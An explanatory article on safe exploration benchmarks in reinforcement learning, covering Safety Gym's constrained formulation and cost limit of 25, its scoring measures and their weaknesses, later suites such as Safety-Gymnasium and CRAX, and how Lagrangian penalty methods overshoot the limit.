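# Safe exploration benchmarks after Safety Gym: Safety-Gymnasium, safe-control-gym and OmniSafe

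## What is safe exploration, and what did Safety Gym propose?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping harmful events rare or absent both during that learning and afterwards. In November 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that gave researchers a common benchmark for the problem. Three later projects, safe-control-gym, Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe, developed its design between 2020 and 2024.

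In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the *agent*. At each time step, the agent observes its surroundings and picks an action according to a rule called its *policy*, which is now usually a neural network. Each action yields a number, the *reward*, which measures how well the task is going. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Over many episodes, the training algorithm changes the policy to make actions that led to high returns more likely.

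To learn which actions earn reward, the agent has to try some whose results it does not know. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's post announcing the suite, gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. Early in training, the arm may flail at random and could hit someone working nearby. A barrier around the arm would prevent this, but a barrier may not be possible for a system that works among people or in many kinds of situations.

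### The problem before Safety Gym

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed safe exploration, which already had a sizable literature, as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Two of the others concern a badly written objective, which may ignore damage the agent does or contain a loophole the agent exploits. A third arises when checking the agent's behaviour often would take too many resources, and a fourth when conditions change after training. In safe exploration, the objective may be correct, and the harm comes from what the agent does not yet know. The paper's running example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet to see what happens.

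Common exploration rules don't account for this danger. Epsilon-greedy picks a random action some fraction of the time, and R-max treats every untried action as promising. Amodei and colleagues thought that more sophisticated strategies could be worse, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan can get into more dangerous situations than one that acts at random. Engineers often handle the danger by hand. For example, they program a learning helicopter to override its policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. That works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all beforehand, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid.

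Amodei and colleagues discussed several more general approaches: learning from human demonstrations, exploring in a simulator first, confining the agent to situations from which it can recover, and letting a trusted policy or a person veto risky actions. They also asked for a suite of toy environments where catastrophes followed enough of a pattern for a clever agent to predict them, but varied enough that agents could not simply memorise them.

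A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a first suite of puzzles on small grids. In the one about safe exploration, a robot must cross an island without touching the water. The two standard agents tested learned the route only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Researchers still use the grids, and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) evaluates agents on five of them. But with only one grid puzzle on safe exploration, the suite did not give the field a standard test for robots that move continuously.

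### A budget for unsafe events

Safety Gym came with a position paper as well as software. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the field should settle on one mathematical statement of the problem, the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward. A CMDP adds one or more *cost* functions, separate from the reward, and a limit for each. With a single cost the problem reads:

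$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, τ is one episode played with it, and r and c are the reward and the cost at step t. 𝔼 is the average over episodes, and a person chooses the cost limit d. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average return among those whose average total cost is at most d. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues set the cost to 1 for any step with an unsafe event, whatever its source, and to 0 for every other step.

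This gives the agent a safety budget. The cost limit in those experiments was 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps, so a policy could act unsafely in one step out of forty and still satisfy the constraint. Because the limit applies to an average, it does not distinguish a policy with 25 unsafe steps in every episode from one with nine safe episodes and a tenth containing 250 unsafe steps. The cost at each step is either 0 or 1, so it also does not distinguish brushing against a fragile object from colliding with a moving one. Setting the limit d to zero would forbid all violations, since the cost is never negative, but the published baselines did not use that limit.

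The framework can express stricter constraints. Ray and colleagues mention a cap on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a set level, a limit on the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes, and a separate limit for each state. Safety Gym supplies only the costs and lets the user choose the form of the constraint and its threshold.

A larger gap, which the Safety Gym paper acknowledges, is that the formula separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones but doesn't address how the agent learns an acceptable one. The simpler robots were trained for ten million steps, and a run of that length could include hundreds of thousands of unsafe steps and still end with a policy inside the limit. This is a serious omission for a problem defined by what happens during learning. The paper fills the gap by also measuring the cost rate, which counts every unsafe step of the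 whole training run.

### Why a constraint and not a penalty

A simpler way to discourage unsafe behaviour is to subtract a penalty from the reward. The agent then maximises the sum of r − λc, where the designer chooses a fixed weight λ. Ray and colleagues gave two arguments against this.

The designer's requirement is a limit on outcomes, such as "no more than 25 unsafe steps per episode", whereas λ sets how heavily safety counts against task reward. Nobody can calculate which λ will meet the limit before running the training. If λ is too small, the agent learns to incur the penalties because the task reward outweighs them, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

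*Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021), a doctoral thesis that restates the case for constraints, includes an experiment that shows how narrow the range of workable penalty weights can be. A simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost when it was outside a safe zone narrower than that circle. With a penalty weight of 1, it pursued the reward and accumulated massive costs. With a weight of 5, it kept its costs down but never learned to earn any reward. The experiment tried only three weights, with one robot on one task, but a fivefold increase was enough to move from one failure to the other, and a designer could not have told from the task where between those weights to look.

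A designer could search for the right weight by training repeatedly. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but on a physical machine every failed attempt is itself unsafe exploration, so the argument is much stronger for real-world training than for simulated training.

They also argue that even if the designer finds a weight that makes the finished policy safe, that weight does not account for the requirement to stay safe throughout training. OpenAI illustrated constrained reinforcement learning with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine at the start, and the car may do best by driving recklessly if trips pay well enough. In the constrained version, the designer fixes an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

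This second argument is weaker than it seems, because an algorithm that raises the penalty in response to collisions must first have collisions. Near the end of their paper, Ray and colleagues make the same point about standard methods that neither store past experience nor build a model of the environment: "they must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them." The constraint therefore gives researchers a standard for judging a training run, but formulating the problem as a CMDP does not establish whether any algorithm can meet that standard from the first step.

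Ray and colleagues also compared constraints with other definitions of safety. Some researchers count an agent as safe if it can undo everything it does, but Ray and colleagues objected that this rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. Others treat safety as one of several objectives to improve together. Ray and colleagues responded that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system usefully safer, and that a constraint expresses this point directly as a limit. They also drew support from systems safety engineering, where practitioners identify hazards and then design the system to avoid them.

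### Does the constraint only move the problem?

Designers who are apt to leave things out of a reward are also apt to leave things out of a cost function, and an agent that respects a faulty constraint can still do harm. Ray and colleagues discussed this criticism themselves, noting that critics see constrained reinforcement learning as moving the alignment problem (getting an agent to behave as its user intends) around without solving it. Much of the safety research of the time instead tried to avoid hand-written specifications by learning objectives from human judgments.

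They replied that the two approaches can be combined, since techniques that learn a reward function from human data can also learn a cost function. They also conjectured that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s makes safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks. For example, a reward for assembling widgets may be of little use to a robot assembling something else, but a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building.

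The claim about transfer is plausible, but its example, "Do not strike a human", is a rule that applies to almost any task. Many real safety requirements depend on the task. For example, a surgical robot has to cut, and a demolition robot has to knock things down. Ray and colleagues offered the claim as a conjecture and did not test it. They listed transferring an agent to a new task under the same safety requirements as future work.

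Results on Safety Gym could not have answered the critics, because its cost function is correct by definition. An event is unsafe exactly when the code labels it unsafe. *AI Safety Gridworlds* also tested for a gap between what the designer wrote and what the designer wanted. In half of its environments, though not the island, Leike and colleagues scored the agent on a performance function that it never observed and that differed from its reward. Safety Gym has the narrower aim of measuring how well an algorithm obeys a cost it receives.

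### Robots, tasks and things to avoid

Safety Gym runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each environment puts one robot on a cluttered floor and gives it one task. Safety issues in robot control inspired the environments, but Ray and colleagues did not try to simulate any real machine exactly.

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels, which it must coordinate to turn or go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and its designers shaped it so that even random movements would keep it upright and carry it some distance.

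The tasks are Goal (drive to a marked area), Button (press the highlighted one of several buttons) and Push (shove a box into a marked area). When the robot succeeds, the environment sets a new target and the episode continues.

Five kinds of object can carry a cost:

- *Hazards* are circles on the floor that the robot should not enter. They have no physical substance, so nothing stops it.
- *Vases* are light blocks that stand for fragile objects. Touching or moving one is unsafe.
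- *Pillars* are rigid, immovable obstacles.
- *Buttons* become unsafe when they are the wrong ones to press.
- *Gremlins* are objects that move about, and the robot has to keep out of their way.

Every combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe, so researchers can use it to check that an algorithm can learn the task at all. Levels 1 and 2 add unsafe objects.

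| Task | What carries a cost at level 1 | What carries a cost at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hazards (one vase is present, but hitting it is free) | More hazards, and vases |
| Button | Hazards, gremlins, wrong buttons | More hazards and gremlins, wrong buttons |
| Push | Hazards (one pillar is present, but hitting it is free) | More hazards, and pillars |

Safety Gym combines three robots, three tasks and three difficulty levels into 27 environments, 18 of which have constraints. Researchers can build more with its construction kit.

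Safety Gym randomises the layout at the start of every episode. Ray and colleagues thought many earlier benchmarks let an agent memorise one safe path, and they wanted to prevent this. The agent has to learn to steer around hazards wherever they are. However, all the layouts of an environment come from the same distribution, and the suite does not reserve any for testing. A good score therefore shows that a policy can cope with new arrangements of familiar objects, but not whether it could cope with an unfamiliar object.

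### One episode of PointGoal1

PointGoal1, the level 1 Goal task with the Point robot, is among the simplest of the constrained environments. It contains one goal, eight hazards and one vase in a square three units on a side, according to the *Goal* documentation page of Safety-Gymnasium, the successor suite that inherited the task. The rest of the procedure is in *engine.py*, the file that builds and runs Safety Gym's environments.

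The software places the robot and the objects at random, keeping minimum distances between them. It then checks that the starting cost is zero, so no episode begins with the robot inside a hazard.

The agent receives readings from motion sensors, such as an accelerometer and a gyroscope, and from three rings of simulated lidar, one each for the goal, the hazards and the vase. Each ring divides the surroundings into 16 directions and gives, for each direction, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the distance to the nearest object of its kind. The policy maps these readings to two numbers between −1 and 1, one for turning and one for driving.

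The reward at each step is proportional to the robot's previous distance from the goal minus its present distance, so moving away gives a negative reward. Reaching the goal area adds a bonus. With the code's default weights of 1, a robot that starts 2 units from the goal and comes within 0.3 units receives 1.7 for progress and 1 for arriving. The goal then moves to a new random place while the hazards stay where they are.

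Suppose a hazard lies on the straight line to the goal. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends inside the hazard's circle, and 0 if it drives around. The hazard does not physically obstruct the robot, change its reward or end the episode. A detour earns the same total progress reward as the direct route, because the gains and losses in distance add up to the same total by any route. But the detour takes more steps, and the episode ends after 1,000, so the robot has less time to reach further goals.

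The conflict between reward and safety in PointGoal1 is therefore mostly between speed and care. A robot that cuts through hazards for 40 steps in an episode has an episodic cost of 40, which exceeds the limit of 25 however many goals it reached, while 20 such steps would be within the limit. The vase shows up on the lidar and can get in the way, but knocking it over adds no cost at this level.

PointGoal1 also has no irreversible events. On the gridworld island, touching the water destroyed the robot and ended the episode. In PointGoal1, the robot can enter a hazard, leave it and carry on, so an algorithm can learn from thousands of such visits. This is convenient for research, but the hazards are milder than the accidents that motivated the work, in which the first mistake may be irreversible.

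### The forecast behind the benchmark

Safety Gym runs in simulation, where a robot that enters a hazard harms nobody. Ray and colleagues justified the benchmark with a forecast about where agents would be trained. Most reinforcement learning successes up to 2019 had relied on simulators, but for many problems, they argued, a simulator would be unavailable or too crude for what the agent learned in it to work in the real environment. They allowed that *sim-to-real transfer*, training a controller in simulation and then running it on a physical robot, might help. But they expected that for very complex systems, and for tasks centred on interaction between people and AI, the difficulty of building useful simulators would "cause a shift towards training directly in the real world."

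The Safety Gym paper gives examples beyond robotics of where safety would matter, including autonomous vehicles, power grids, recommender systems that might expose users to harmful content, and question-answering systems that might give false answers about medical emergencies.

Amodei and colleagues had taken a more mixed view three years earlier. They listed simulated exploration as one promising route to safety, since an agent might learn about danger in a simulator and then act more conservatively outside it, but they thought some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary.

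The importance of Safety Gym's training-time measure depends on where agents do most of their learning. If they learn mostly on physical machines or among real users, every unsafe step in training could cause injury or loss, so halving the cost rate is a meaningful improvement. If they learn mostly in simulators, unsafe training steps are harmless, and only the finished policy's behavior outside the simulator matters. In that case, the training-time measure and much of the argument against fixed penalties would matter less than the Safety Gym paper assumed.

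## How is safety scored, and which measures became standard?

Safety Gym scores a training run with three numbers: the average return, the average episodic cost and the cost rate. Ray and colleagues define them as

$$J_r=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big],\qquad J_c=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big],\qquad \rho_c=\frac{\text{sum of all costs in training}}{\text{number of training steps}}$$

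The return J_r and the episodic cost J_c are the two averages in the constrained problem. Both describe the policy at one point in training, and comparisons between algorithms use their final values. The cost rate ρ_c is computed over the whole run, so it is the only one of the three that measures how safely the agent explored.

Before Safety Gym, researchers had no agreed way to measure safety during learning. Some plotted each algorithm's cost over time and preferred algorithms with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Others counted how often the agent entered an undesired state during training. The cost rate is this kind of count divided by the length of the run.

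### Ranking and normalisation

Safety Gym ranks every policy over the cost limit below every policy within it. With a limit of 25, for example, a policy with a return of 20 and an episodic cost of 26 ranks below one with a return of 2 and an episodic cost of 24. If two policies are within the limit and were trained equally long, one ranks higher if it is better on either return or cost rate and at least as good on the other. The rule does not rank them if one has the better return and the other has the lower cost rate.

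Return has to be reported alongside cost because an agent can avoid harm by doing very little. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) gives an example from MetaDrive, a driving simulator. On the hardest setting, a new method cut the share of drives ending in catastrophe from 31.6% to 19.4%. But in 28.6% of its drives, the car incurred no cost and earned almost no return, compared with 5.2% for the older method, so passivity may explain part of the improvement.

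Returns and costs differ in scale from task to task, so Ray and colleagues normalise them before averaging across tasks. Their reference point is PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small, bounded steps. They train it on the reward alone, with no information about costs, and compute

$$\bar J_r=\frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}},\qquad \bar M_c=\frac{\max(0,\;J_c-d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\;J_c^{\text{PPO}}-d)},\qquad \bar\rho_c=\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{\text{PPO}}}$$

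where d is the cost limit and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose PPO has an episodic cost of 75 on some task and the limit is 25. A policy with an episodic cost of 35 then has a normalised violation of (35 − 25)/(75 − 25) = 0.2. Policies with episodic costs of 25 and 10 both have a violation of 0, so an algorithm cannot make up for breaking the limit on one task by being extra careful on another.

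### What a limit of 25 allows

If episodes average exactly Safety Gym's cost limit of 25 per 1,000 steps over a whole training run, the cost rate is 25/1,000 = 0.025. Ray and colleagues treat a run with this rate as approximately satisfying the constraint throughout training.

At that rate, a 10-million-step run with Point or Car contains 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo trained for 100 million steps, of which 2.5 million would be unsafe.

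The limit of 25 has since become a convention. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 25 with 1,000-step episodes on the Goal and Button tasks, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the "native cost limit" of Safety-Gymnasium. The MetaDrive experiments also used it, although driving has little in common with these robot navigation tasks.

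A cost limit of 25 is stricter on some tasks than on others. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs on graphics processors, keeps this limit but makes some costs grow with how far the robot has entered a hazard, so a cost of 25 on those tasks no longer means 25 unsafe steps. On two of the easiest-level tasks, even PPO trained without any constraint stays within the limit, so the limit is not a useful test there. Tomilin and colleagues also trained one constrained algorithm with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it. The amount of reward that an algorithm appears to give up for safety therefore depends on a limit that most researchers have adopted from earlier work.

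### What the cost rate leaves out

Two training runs can have the same cost rate even though their agents behave very differently. Suppose each run has 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, and the cost limit is 25 per episode. In the *steady* run, every episode has a cost of 25, so the agent never exceeds the limit but never improves. In the *front-loaded* run, each of the first 2,500 episodes has a cost of 100, four times the limit, and the rest have a cost of zero. Both runs contain 250,000 unsafe steps and have a cost rate of 0.025.

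If every unsafe step does the same harm, the two runs did equal harm and the front-loaded run produced the better policy. If harm grows faster than the number of unsafe steps, or if a regulator would stop the work after the first hundred bad episodes, the steady run is better. The cost rate does not show which run is better. The final episodic cost is lower for the front-loaded run, but it excludes unsafe steps from earlier in training.

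Ray and colleagues themselves pointed out a similar weakness. A run whose costs swing widely can have the same cost rate as a run with constant costs, even though its instability makes it clearly less desirable. For example, a run that alternates between 100 episodes with a cost of 50 each and 100 episodes with zero cost also has a cost rate of 0.025. Its final episodic cost is either 0 or 50, depending on when training stops.

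The Safety Gym paper says its choice of cost rate is likely to be controversial and gives several reasons for using it. A lower rate means fewer unsafe events. Dividing total cost by the number of steps makes runs of different lengths easier to compare. Multiplying the rate by the episode length gives the average cost of a training episode, which can be compared directly with the cost limit.

Finally, they argued against counting only the costs above the limit. They reasoned that equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk, so a measure should count all costs. An excess-only measure would give the steady run a perfect score of zero despite its 250,000 unsafe steps.

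These arguments hold if unsafe steps are about equally harmful, as Safety Gym's costs of 0 and 1 already assume. The argument about runs of unequal length is weaker, and Ray and colleagues acknowledged that a much longer run could "average away" early harm. If the front-loaded run continued to 100 million steps without another violation, its cost rate would fall from 0.025 to 0.0025, though it would still include the same 250,000 unsafe steps.

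### Later benchmarks score the final policy

The ranking rule and the limit of 25 lasted, but the cost rate did not become standard. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, fill their main tables with two numbers per task, both measured on the trained policy. They express reward as a fraction of PPO's reward, and cost as a fraction of the limit, so that anything above 1.00 is a violation. On PointGoal1, PPO scores 1.93, or about 48 unsafe steps per episode. TRPO-Lag scores 0.91, or about 23. (TRPO is another standard algorithm that improves a policy in bounded steps. TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag are versions that subtract the cost from the reward, with a weight that rises while the policy exceeds the limit.)

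The tables distinguish results within the limit from those over it and highlight the highest reward within the limit, much as Safety Gym's rule would. A table comparing different implementations of the same algorithms also gives the ratio of average reward to average cost, which fits poorly with the rule because it can be higher for a method that breaks the limit than for one that meets it. For example, a method over the limit with a reward of 1.00 and a cost of 1.25 has a ratio of 0.80, while one within the limit with a reward of 0.50 and a cost of 0.90 has a ratio of only 0.56.

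Ji and colleagues chart the costs that each algorithm incurred during training, sorted into bands from "Strongly Unsafe" to "Strongly Safe". The chart shows how much each algorithm's behaviour varied, but the main tables have no column for training costs.

In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues run each final policy for 128 episodes and call it safe if its average cost is below 25. They count the tasks on which each algorithm is safe, and the tasks on which it earns the highest reward of any safe algorithm. Safe-control-gym reports the share of time that a robot spends violating constraints.

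### Do researchers still report costs during training?

Papers that propose new algorithms often do, but each tends to use its own measure:

- *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) adds up all violations of the limit over training and calls the sum "cost regret". TRPO-Lag ended its runs within the limit, but its regret was notably higher than that of the other safe methods because its costs kept swinging around the limit.
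- *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) looks only at policy updates made close to the limit and reports the share that violated it.
- *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) plots the running total of violations against training steps.
- *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) gives the share of training episodes over the limit, the average excess in those episodes, and the average cost of all training episodes. If all episodes have the same length, this last number is the cost rate multiplied by that length.
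- *CSPO* (2026) gives the share of training epochs (rounds of training) whose average cost was over the limit, but starts counting only after the first 30% of training. It also measures how quickly the algorithm returns to the limit after a violation.

CRAX has a training measure too, in an appendix. Its *cumulative violation* is the average overshoot during training as a fraction of the limit:

$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\;0\big)\,dt$$

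Here Ĉ(t) is the episodic cost of the policy after t steps, and training lasts from T₀ to T₁. On one task, a humanoid robot with a speed limit, all the constrained methods compared finished training within the limit, but all except one had exceeded it earlier in training.

Applying several of these measures to the steady, front-loaded and oscillating runs shows how much depends on the choice.

| Measure | Steady | Front-loaded | Oscillating |
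|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe steps in training | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Cost rate | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Episodic cost at the end | 25 | 0 | 0 or 50 |
| Share of training episodes over the limit | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Average excess in those episodes | none | 75 | 25 |
| Cumulative violation (CRAX) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Share of epochs over the limit after the first 30% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

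The front-loaded run has the highest cumulative violation of the three, but ties for the lowest if counting starts after 30% of training. Starting late is reasonable for studying whether an algorithm settles down, but poor for studying safe exploration because it leaves out the period when the agent has learned least.

Other recent work reports costs during training only as curves. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) plots costs throughout training but bases its summary scores on the last 10% of it. Such plots show whether one method had more spikes than another, which is roughly how researchers compared methods before Safety Gym. Researchers are still interested in costs during training, but they no longer share a common measure of them, so results from different papers are hard to compare.

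### Stricter constraints than an average

All these scores are based on a limit on the average total cost per episode. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write a safety constraint and lists this one among the most popular. The survey attributes its popularity partly to convenience, since the expected total cost has the same mathematical form as the expected total reward. An algorithm can therefore combine the two with a weight and optimise the result, as Lagrangian methods do.

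An average limit of 25 treats an *even* policy, with 25 unsafe steps in every episode, like an *uneven* one, with 250 in every tenth episode and none in the rest. Other constraints tell them apart:

- A *chance constraint* caps the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some level C, written P(Σcₜ > C) ≤ δ. With C = 25 and δ = 0.05, the uneven policy fails, because one episode in ten is over the level, and the even policy passes.
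- A *tail-risk constraint* limits the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes. Over the worst half, the even policy averages 25 and the uneven one 50. Over the worst tenth, the uneven policy averages 250.
- An *almost-sure budget* requires every episode to stay within the limit, P(Σcₜ ≤ d) = 1. Only the even policy passes.
- A *per-step constraint* applies to every single step, P(cₜ ≤ ξ) = 1 for all t. With the threshold ξ at 0, both policies fail.

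*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a simple example where the best policy under a limit on average damage causes widely varying damage from episode to episode. The agent repeatedly chooses whether to take an action that earns reward and causes damage. If expected damage may be at most c, the best policy takes that action with probability c/(1 + c) each time. For a limit of 5, the probability is 5/6, so some episodes have no damage and others have far more than 5. If the limit of 5 must instead hold almost surely, the best policy causes exactly 5 in every episode.

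An average limit can enforce a chance constraint, but only if it is extremely tight. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once in an episode is never more than the expected number of unsafe steps. Limiting that probability to 1% this way requires an average budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode. A budget of 25 guarantees nothing, since a probability can't exceed 1. The average limit is also stricter than the chance constraint it enforces. A policy with 250 unsafe steps in one episode out of 200, and none in the others, meets the 1% requirement, but its average of 1.25 exceeds the budget of 0.01. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a suitable cost function can make an average constraint imply a probabilistic one, but that the two are not equivalent.

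Per-step constraints come closest to the ordinary meaning of safe exploration. According to Wachi and colleagues, researchers have used them to keep an agent safe even while it learns, with planetary exploration and medical treatment in mind. Safety Gym's average budget is much more lenient.

Zhang and colleagues argue for per-step constraints because an agent can keep its total cost below the limit and still be unsafe at particular moments. To avoid overly cautious policies, however, they relax this requirement in their experiments. They allow the expected sum of future costs from each state to reach 0.1, with costs discounted by 1% per step. A certain violation 230 steps ahead would count as about 0.099 and so fall within the limit.

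### Measuring the longest unsafe streak

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, criticise the cost rate for a different reason. It can be the same for an agent that briefly enters a hazard many times and one that stays inside. They consider long stays more harmful and less useful for learning, because brief crossings show the agent where the boundary is. The claim about harm suits dangers such as overheating or speeding better than collisions, since a single step is enough to hit a pedestrian.

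Their measure is the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps*, or EMCC. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose a part of training, usually the first, middle or last third.
2. For each episode in it, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide by the length of the episode.
3. Take the highest of these values in each rollout, the batch of episodes that the algorithm collects between updates of its policy.
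4. Keep only the worst rollouts, for example the worst 10%.
5. Average their values.

Suppose two 50-step episodes each contain eight unsafe steps. The episode in which all eight are consecutive scores 8/50 = 0.16, while the one whose longest streak is three scores 3/50 = 0.06. Dividing by the length also matters on tasks where a robot can fall over and end the episode early, since its total cost may then be low only because the episode was short.

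Eckel and colleagues tested five algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In SafetyPointCircle1, the robot earns reward for moving along a circle and incurs costs for leaving a bounded area. The results for three of the algorithms, with EMCC taken over the worst 10% of rollouts in the first third of training, were:

| Algorithm | Cost rate | Early EMCC | Final episodic cost | Episodes per rollout |
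|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | 0.17 | 0.83 | 74.73 | 20 |
| WCSAC | 0.18 | 0.84 | 92.67 | 1 |
| SAC-LB | 0.24 | 0.70 | 119.53 | 1 |

SAC-LB and WCSAC build on soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored past experience. SAC-LB replaces the adjustable weight on cost with a smooth barrier near the limit, and WCSAC constrains the average cost of the worst half of episodes. TRPO-Lag has a lower cost rate than SAC-LB (0.17 against 0.24) but longer early streaks. In the worst early rollouts, the longest streak lasted 83% of an episode on average for TRPO-Lag and 70% for SAC-LB.

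That comparison is not quite fair to TRPO-Lag, because EMCC takes the worst episode of each rollout, and TRPO-Lag collected 20 episodes per rollout while SAC-LB collected one. If 2% of episodes were unsafe from start to finish and the rest were entirely safe, the worst 10% of rollouts would average 0.2 with one episode per rollout. With 20 per rollout, about a third of rollouts would contain a fully unsafe episode, so the worst 10% would average 1.0, even though the agent behaved identically.

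Comparing WCSAC with SAC-LB is a cleaner test because WCSAC also collected one episode at a time. WCSAC has a lower cost rate but longer early streaks, so the two measures disagree even without the difference in rollouts. The evidence is still limited because each algorithm had only three training runs. All three algorithms also finished far above the limit of 25, so none is acceptable by Safety Gym's rule.

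To make such tests quicker, Eckel and colleagues built Circle2D, four small tasks with episodes of at most 50 steps and a cost limit of 5. The agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a circle, but the circle is a forbidden region, so the agent has to go around it and approach through a corridor on the far side. The region is solid at level 0, but the agent can enter it at higher levels. Levels 2 and 3 also add dead ends where a cautious agent may get stuck.

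Circle2D also showed a weakness of EMCC. On levels 1 to 3, TRPO-Lag had the lowest scores late in training because it had settled on the shortest path, straight through the forbidden region. Its streaks were short, but its final episodic cost was about 9, nearly twice the limit. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the episodic cost, since a low and steady score can mean an agent has stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy.

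## How do Lagrangian methods work, and why did they lead on Safety Gym?

Ray and colleagues tested three constrained algorithms on Safety Gym. Two were Lagrangian methods, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag, which add an adjustable penalty to a standard algorithm. The third, CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization), is more elaborate and is designed to respect the cost limit at every update. Unlike CPO, the Lagrangian methods mostly met the limit, but they lost most of their reward in doing so.

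### From a constraint to an adjustable penalty

Let J_r(θ) be the return and J_c(θ) the episodic cost of a policy whose neural network has weights θ. The constrained problem is to maximise J_r while keeping J_c at or below the limit d. A Lagrangian method replaces it with a problem that has no constraint:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; L(\theta,\lambda)=J_r(\theta)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\theta)-d\big)$$

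The multiplier λ is the weight on cost. For a fixed policy, the inner minimum is the lowest value of L over λ. If the policy is within the limit, the term in brackets is zero or negative, so L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. If the policy is over the limit, L falls without bound as λ grows. The outer maximum is therefore the highest return among policies within the limit, and the policy that achieves it solves the original problem.

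Solving the inner problem exactly at each update would make λ jump between zero and infinity. In practice, the algorithm alternates between two small steps:

1. *Policy step.* Improve the policy on J_r − λJ_c, using PPO or TRPO. The term λd is constant during this step, so it drops out.
2. *Multiplier step.* Measure the new policy's cost and set λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is a small step size.

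The multiplier λ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. It stops changing when the cost equals the limit, or when λ is zero and the cost is below the limit. The algorithm searches for the penalty weight during training, so the designer no longer has to guess it.

### Why the cost overshoots

A toy model shows how this search can go wrong. Let η = 0.01 and d = 25, with λ starting at 0 and the policy starting at a cost of 75. Each policy step changes the cost by 20 − 40λ, because pursuing reward adds 20 and the penalty removes 40 per unit of λ. The cost cannot fall below zero. Setting λ to 0.5 would hold the cost steady.

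In round 1, λ becomes 0 + 0.01 × (75 − 25) = 0.5, so the cost stays at 75. In round 2, λ rises to 1.0 and the cost falls by 20 to 55. The next rounds follow the same rule:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 75 | 75 | 55 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 24 | 40 | 49 | 49 | 40 |
| New λ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.03 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

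The cost drops below the limit in round 4, but λ is then 1.28, more than twice what it needs to be, because it is a running sum of earlier violations. The policy stays needlessly cautious until λ falls, but by then λ is too low, and the cost climbs to 49, almost twice the limit. The cost averages about 21 over rounds 4 to 14, which is within the limit, but it exceeds the limit in four of those eleven rounds.

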